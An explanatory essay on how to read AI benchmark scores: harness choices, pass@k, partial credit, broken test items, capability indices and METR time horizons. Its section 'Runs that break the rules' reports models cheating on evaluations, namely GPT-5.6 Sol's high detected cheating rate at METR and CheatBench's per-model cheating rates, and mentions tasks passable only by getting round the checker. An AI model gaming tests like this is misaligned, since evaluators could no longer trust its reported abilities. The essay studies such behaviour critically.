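The two headline figures come from different rows, but the gap is almost as wide at maximum effort, where Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", its score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

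OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

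ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so tests should use the same settings.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the objection is reasonable. Testing every model with the same harness can still put some at a disadvantage, just as making everyone write an exam with their right hand would disadvantage left-handers. However, if each company uses its own harness, a higher score may only reflect better software around the model. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard figure, which is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter figure, which is a better guide to what OpenAI's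 customers will get.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a common mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's release was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same two figures, with a footnote about Astra's harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but the gap is about 55 points rather than 92.

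### How many attempts, and at what cost

Many tests give a system several attempts at each item. *Pass@k* is the share of items that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If every attempt at an item has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a system has a 10% chance of solving each item on any one attempt, its chance of solving an item at least once in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. It therefore scores about 65% on pass@10.

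Whether that counts as solving 65% of the items depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. If the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, a computer can check all ten attempts and keep one that works. The model and the checker together produce a proof 65% of the time, and the only drawback is having to run the extra attempts. But if the task is a medical diagnosis that no test can confirm, the doctor has ten answers and no way to tell which is right. If exactly one is right, picking at random gives a 10% chance of choosing it. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right one comes up more often than any single wrong one.

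Multiple-choice questions are an extreme case. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt, so their pass@10 is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%.

For some tasks, a second attempt can't undo the harm from a failed first one, as when an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong client. A better measure for these tasks is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, $p^k$, where $p$ is the success rate on a single attempt. A system with a 90% success rate completes ten such tasks without a mistake only 35% of the time.

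We can't work out a system's pass@k on a benchmark from its single-attempt score. Suppose a system averages 10% on a ten-item benchmark. If it has a 10% chance of solving each item on each attempt, its pass@10 will be about 65%. If it always solves one item and never solves the other nine, its pass@10 will still be 10%.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, fall between these extremes. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four independent attempts. Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it rarely or never solves, and more attempts would probably not help much.

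Epoch AI has published both kinds of score for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved 8 different problems across the two runs, for a pass@2 of 17%. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* counts every problem that any model had solved in any run, which Epoch AI calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink". That total was 17 of 48 (35%), while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%) in the best single run. These models are now old, but no single system had scored 35% at the time.

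Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. OpenAI's table for Astra gives the highest scores at any effort level, which favours lucky runs. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum effort, and the difference may well be luck.

An attempt also needs a limit, and the same limit can affect two systems very differently. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The main results allow an agent 500 steps, each consisting of looking at the screen and acting once.

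GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task and did about as well with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, averaged 318. Since no attempt could exceed 500 steps, at least 48% of Claude's attempts must have exceeded 150, and the lower limit would have cut them short.

Ranking the models by cost per completed task changes the order again. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, 20.6%, at about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $26 per attempt, or roughly $200 per completed task. MiniMax M3, a much weaker model, completed 4.6% at about $2.40 per attempt, or just over $50 per completed task, though the tasks it completed were presumably among the easiest.

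### Full or partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* marks the final result of each task against a list of checkpoints, 27 on average. A task counts towards the completion rate only if the agent gets full credit for it. The partial score is the average credit over all tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same test. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the agent must have earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete.

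Suppose an agent files an expense claim with the right amount, account code and receipts but the wrong employee number. The company will still reject the claim. On long tasks, even a low error rate leads to many failures of this kind. If an agent had a 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete the whole task only 25% of the time ($0.95^{27}$).

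In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Compared with the 20.6% from June, this looks like a huge advance in three months. But the two scores have little in common apart from the benchmark's name:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| Credit | Full completion only | Partial |
| Benchmark release | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |
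| Tasks | All 108 | Those that work without internet access |

Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer match, though the release and the tasks still differ. OpenAI's table also gives partial scores on the August release of 65.7% for Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, so Astra's 72.6% is only 2.4 points above its best rival there. We can't convert that 72.6% into a completion rate, which could be anywhere from 0, if Astra left something unfinished in every task, to 72.6%, if it earned nothing on the tasks it didn't complete.

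The choice of rule can also change which model is ahead. When the agents could take several actions per step, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%. Neither gap is large for 108 tasks. Opus 4.7's completion rate was 13.9% with one action per step and 18.2% with several, while its partial score was almost the same, 49.1% and 48.9%, so the difference was visible only in the completion rate.

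The completion rate is the better measure if nobody will check the work before it is used. Partial credit is more useful if a person will finish the job, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the agent saved 90% of the person's time. The missing checkpoints may be the hardest part of the task, and finding an agent's mistake can take longer than doing the work from scratch.

Two scores under the same rule may still come from different graders. AI judges decide about 11.5% of the credit on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's builders used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a new harness on the same benchmark, used Qwen 3.7-Plus. Its agent could also run typed commands directly, while the official baselines mostly worked through the screen. A higher score than the baselines' could come from the harness's design, the extra tool or a more lenient judge.

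ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, the median for people who completed the level. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones, presumably because people lose credit for wasted actions and unfinished levels. Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it solved.

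### Runs that break the rules

Sometimes a model gets the required result by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. The tester then has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

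| How METR counted the rule-breaking runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of how to count rule-breaking attempts also affects an ordinary percentage. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed within the rules, 30 fail and 20 break the rules. Counting the 20 as failures gives a score of 50%. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and counting them as successes gives 70%.

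METR's estimates are much further apart than these because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR left out the rule-breaking runs, it had no data for several of those tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating runs as failures is the strictest method. It correctly records that the model didn't do the task as instructed, but it underestimates a model that could have done it honestly. Leaving these runs out is fair only if the model would have done about as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass by any means. If METR doesn't detect the cheating, the run counts as a success under all three methods.

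METR's standard method is the most sensible default for a claim about what a model can do within the rules. But METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

The choice of method matters more for comparing models when they cheat at different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety on which cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Those rates apply to CheatBench's own tasks, but if the models behaved similarly elsewhere, a strict rule would lower Grok's score far more than Opus's. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, and Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench,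 says that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps.

Human judges are an alternative to automatic checks, and some tasks require them. In November 2026 METR released an update to its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. A model can't pass a test like this by exploiting a bug in a checking program, but the result depends on what the judges mean by "useful", and more lenient judges might have accepted a few.

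### Items that nobody can pass

An item may also be impossible to pass because its makers got something wrong. The question may leave out necessary information, for example, or the grader may reject good answers. If 10% of a benchmark's items are like this, a perfect solver scores only 90%. In general, if nobody can pass a share $u$ of the items, a system that solves a share $q$ of the others scores

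$$(1-u)\,q.$$

With $u = 0.1$, a score of 81% means the system solved 90% of the sound items. The impossible items also make differences near the top look smaller. Out of every 90 sound items, a system that scores 85% fails 5 and one that scores 88% fails only 2, although their scores are just three points apart.

Errors can be widespread even in a benchmark that experts have written and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised benchmark, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

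Some errors leave a problem solvable, and correcting one can take more than changing the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. One fixed a fault in the grader, so Epoch regraded the answers it already had and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other fixed an error in the question itself, so Epoch had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10%, and only two got it right.

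If the seven problems that Epoch removed from Tier 4 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score on the old version was 43 out of 50, or 86%. The 97.6% that OpenAI reports for Astra on the new version therefore isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on the old one. But the errors can't explain most of the difference. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible, GPT-5.2 Pro, with 15 successes, would have solved only about half of the sound ones.

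Graders also make mistakes on tasks that are possible. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. Another 7 were attempts at broken tasks, including one to report the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. Together, these 23 cases mean that 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

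If these rates applied to a benchmark on which an agent scores 50%, accepting the valid work and dropping the broken tasks would raise its score to about 57%. But Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they can't say how many recorded successes were undeserved, and correcting those would lower the score.

As models improve, the faulty items make up a growing share of the tasks they haven't solved. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard*, using the development record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which agents work in a computer's command line. The record covers 639 scored tasks, including 125 that no agent had passed honestly. For each of the 125, the researchers checked whether the task author's own solution passed, whether technical breakdowns had caused most of the failures, and whether an agent could pass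 only by getting round the checker.

| Result of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Author's solution passes and the audit found no other fault | 78 |
| Author's solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by getting round the checker | 4 |
| Not enough evidence that the task is solvable | 21 |

One task in the third row had 18 attempts, all of which broke down before the agent had done any real work. A task in the first row had 33 failed attempts, but its author's solution passed. Both tasks have a success rate of 0%, but only the 33 failures are evidence about what the agents can do.

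The audit found faults in 26 of the 639 tasks, so an honest agent that solved all the others would score 96%. If the 21 uncertain tasks are also impossible, the maximum score is 93%. That is a modest reduction, but these tasks make up between 21% and 38% of the 125 that no agent had passed, so counting all 125 as room for improvement would considerably overestimate how much agents can improve.

The other 78 tasks aren't necessarily hard, either. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the author's solution. The checker might still reject other valid solutions, and an agent may have failed because of a set-up problem unrelated to the skill the task was meant to test.

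### What a score has to state

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues treat every score as conditional on the circumstances of the test, including the checker, the harness, the budget and the policy on retries. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know the following about both:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- the benchmark's release, and which of its items the system attempted
- the harness, including its prompts, tools and memory
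- the number of attempts, how many had to succeed, and how the tester chose the answer
- the limit on steps, time, text or money
- the credit for unfinished work, and who or what graded it
- the treatment of runs that broke the rules
- the number of items that may be impossible to pass.

If two scores differ on one of these points, it is safest to retest one system under the other's rules. A standard correction won't work, because a rule's effect depends on the rest of the test. For example, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by more than 80 at low effort.

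## Putting many tests on one scale

Two models can get the same score on a benchmark but differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. o1 and o3 would probably both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use these examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to explain why no single benchmark can track AI progress for long. They propose an index that places models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models took different tests.

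### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The method is close to item response theory, which lets psychologists compare people who answered different questions. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one large question:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

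$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of the others.

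Rearranging the equation turns a score $s$ into a distance:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With a slope of 1, a score of 88% puts a model $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ units above the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 27% puts a model about 1 unit below it, since $\ln(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$. Two models with these scores are about 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

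Two benchmarks can be put on one scale if the same model has taken both. Suppose model X scores 27% and model Y scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Y then takes a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and scores 27%. Y is 2 units above the first benchmark and 1 unit below the second, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model Z takes only the harder one and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark, 2 above Y and 5 above X. X and Z have never taken the same test, but the equation predicts that X would score about 2% on the harder benchmark and Z about 98% on the easier one.

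Real scores don't fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models link the benchmarks only weakly.

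Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because question-level results often aren't available. They concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without adding any data.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

The equation uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes nothing. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit.

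Ho and colleagues chose to give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. GPT-5's number is 66% higher, but adding 10 to both would make it only 9% higher, so the percentage is meaningless.

Epoch AI, which developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind, publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its zero and unit differ from the original's, so GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 and estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

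Whether one of two closely matched models is ahead can depend on the index. In November 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Astra was three points behind on a rival index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65.

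### What the first version found

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

They also checked whether AI companies had inflated their scores by concentrating on well-known benchmarks. Models did better on benchmarks the companies publicise than on those they don't by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

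They searched for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so the scores are a poor measure of how far the benchmarks exceed the models' abilities.

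### METR's time horizon

An index point has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon measures difficulty in units that people already use, the hours that a skilled person would need. The method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, has four steps:

1. Pay experts to do each task as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
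2. Run the AI agent on every task several times.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

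This has the same form as Epoch's equation, with $\ln h$ as the model's capability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that difficulty here comes from timing people on the task, whereas Epoch estimates it from the AI scores.

With a slope $\beta$ of 1, the formula simplifies to $h/(h+t)$. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

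METR also warns that the horizon isn't how long an AI system can work on its own, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

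The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR says its contractors have about five years' experience on average, but thinks they probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. If every time is too long by the same factor, so are the horizons, but their doubling time doesn't change. If the factor is larger for long tasks than for short ones, the doubling time is wrong as well.

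The original paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR later recalculated the figures for 14 models using a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

### Why figures above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks the agent usually completes and others it usually fails. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most took 8 hours or less. If an agent completes many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where its success rate would fall below 50%.

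This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range widely because of the same shortage of long tasks.

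A long estimated horizon can also shrink when a model does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6 failed a few short tasks, and counting those failures as passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, according to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*. One curve has to fit all the tasks, so unexpected failures on short ones make it shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

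According to Newsroom America, METR used longer tasks in its November 2026 update and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### No good y-axis

Lewis argues that we can't use any of these measures to determine how much better one AI system is than another. That would require an *interval scale*, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The Celsius scale is an example, because the step from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 40. The shape of a chart of AI progress is meaningful only if its vertical axis is an interval scale.

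Three OpenAI models show the difficulty. The table combines Ho and colleagues' capability estimates with METR's horizons, as Lee rounds them:

| Model | Release | Capability | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but o1 is about 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the capability scale and only about 20% of the way in minutes. Progress per month was about 1.4 times as fast after o1 as before it on the capability scale, and ten times as fast in minutes.

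The two columns are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict METR's horizons well from their own index with the formula

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

When the index rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold annually. A straight line on Epoch's chart can therefore describe the same progress as an exponential curve on METR's, and Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same with different axes.

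The spacing on Epoch's scale comes from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a gain from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as about 1 unit, as does a gain from 88% to 95%. If capability rose linearly with the score, the first gain would count for more than three times as much as the second.

Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with such a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The two predicted scores not used in the fit about equally well, so the data gave no good reason to prefer either.

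Lewis considers this choice a minor problem if every benchmark has the same type of curve, because the broad trend stays similar. The more serious problem is the assumption that they all do. Suppose each benchmark may have its own rising curve $f_b$, so that a model of capability $C$ scores $f_b(C)$. We can then stretch the capability scale with any increasing function $g$, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match:

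$$f_b(C) = \big(f_b \circ g^{-1}\big)\big(g(C)\big).$$

Every predicted score stays the same, so no amount of benchmark data gives a reason to prefer the original scale to the stretched one. The scores still determine the order of the models, but not the distances between them.

A stricter version of item response theory, in which every benchmark has a slope of 1, does give the unit a definite meaning. Each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on any task by $e$, or about 2.7. Chess ratings work the same way, with a fixed difference in rating giving the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. Winning is more or less what we mean by ability in chess, but someone with twice the odds of answering maths questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

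### Exponential time from a linear score

METR's scale may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is the same length whoever measures it. The logarithm of the time horizon is close to linear in the raw score, which is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Lewis finds that the horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points added to that score.

The choice of tasks roughly explains why. Going from one second to 16 hours takes almost 16 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over these doublings, each doubling contains about $100/16 \approx 6\%$ of the tasks, so a model gains about 6 points when it can handle tasks twice as long. If its score rises by 6 points every few months, its horizon doubles every few months, which is exponential growth.

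That growth is a real finding about the tasks, since METR measured the human times separately. But it may have as much to do with people as with AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would take someone else weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on some tasks taken from its code.

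Treating hours as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single update would count as more progress than all the AI research before it. On a scale of doublings, the update was about 1.3 doublings, compared with 14 from one second to 293 minutes.

Doublings aren't equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. The reanalysis found that difficulty rose very little between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this measure, most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 in the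 table above was in the easy range, so progress since o1 would look even faster by comparison.

### When a change of test looks like acceleration

People usually design new benchmarks to distinguish between the best models of the day. Harder tests replace easy ones, often in the subjects where models are improving fastest. An index can then start rising faster even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

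Suppose models gain 2 units a year in coding and 0.5 in everything else. An index with a quarter of its weight on coding would rise by 0.875 units a year. If new benchmarks increased that weight to three quarters, the index would rise by 1.625 units a year, nearly twice as fast. The ECI isn't a simple average, but Lewis argues that a similar shift may have occurred in 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning appeared along with many new benchmarks in maths and coding.

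Steeper slopes could also have contributed. If two models score 27% and 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, they are about 1 unit apart. If the fit wrongly sets the slope to 1, they will seem 2 units apart. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep when the fit has no penalty on extreme values. The penalty may therefore be flattening the newer slopes and exaggerating the gaps between recent models.

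METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, but this may not confirm Epoch's finding, because METR's mix of tasks could explain it. The original tasks combined a set of very short ones with a set of much longer ones, and Lewis notes that the pace increased at about the point where models moved from the first set to the second. A long task is a chain of shorter steps, so a small gain in reliability on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing the task. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

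Lewis admits that the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive. Reasoning models were also a real technical advance, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had contributed nothing. But Epoch's and METR's results may share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found one in three of them. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models work on without external tools. Epoch AI says that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of set-up, and that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and maths, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not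 have sped up as much.

### Order, rate and acceleration

An index is most reliable for ranking models. Stretching the scale can't change their order, and large gaps between models usually remain when the benchmarks change, though small gaps may not. In Ho and colleagues' results, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

Time lags can also be compared without knowing how much capability a unit represents. If one company's model reaches a level six months after a rival's did, the lag is six months however we stretch the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that several leading companies were within a year of each other, and probably within a few months.

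Rates are meaningful only in their own units. Anyone with the data can check claims such as "the best models gained 14 ECI points a year" or "the horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every seven months", and these claims can support short-term forecasts of the same measure. But neither means that AI became a fixed amount more capable each year. According to Lewis, Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the ECI, but still treats the index as linear in capability. The assumption of linearity is much harder to defend than the first point.

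An exponential curve fitted METR's time-horizon results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. But it expects the horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so the horizon for software can't be applied to work in general.

Acceleration is the hardest claim to establish, because it requires comparing the sizes of steps at opposite ends of the scale. METR made such a claim in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its best guess, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure,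 and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

Part of the case for acceleration is a bend in Anthropic's ECI scores around October 2025. The bend depends on three internal models that are stronger than any the public has seen. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without those models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

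The bend is good evidence that Anthropic's models began gaining index points faster. It is weaker evidence that their capability began growing faster, because the scale may be stretched above a certain score. Comparing companies could help test this. If the scale is stretched, every company's line should steepen when it passes that score, whatever the date. If Anthropic's progress sped up instead, a rival's line needn't steepen when it later reaches the score Anthropic had in October 2025.

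### Capability and generality

Even a perfect interval scale would not measure how consistent a system is. Hernández-Orallo and several co-authors therefore separate *capability* from *generality*. Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, so it increases when a system solves more tasks at each difficulty level or solves harder ones. Generality, as in Dhar and colleagues' measure, is higher when the successes are less spread out.

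METR's formula makes the difference easy to see. These three imaginary agents all have a 50% horizon of 4 hours, but different slopes:

| Slope $\beta$ | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 2 hours |

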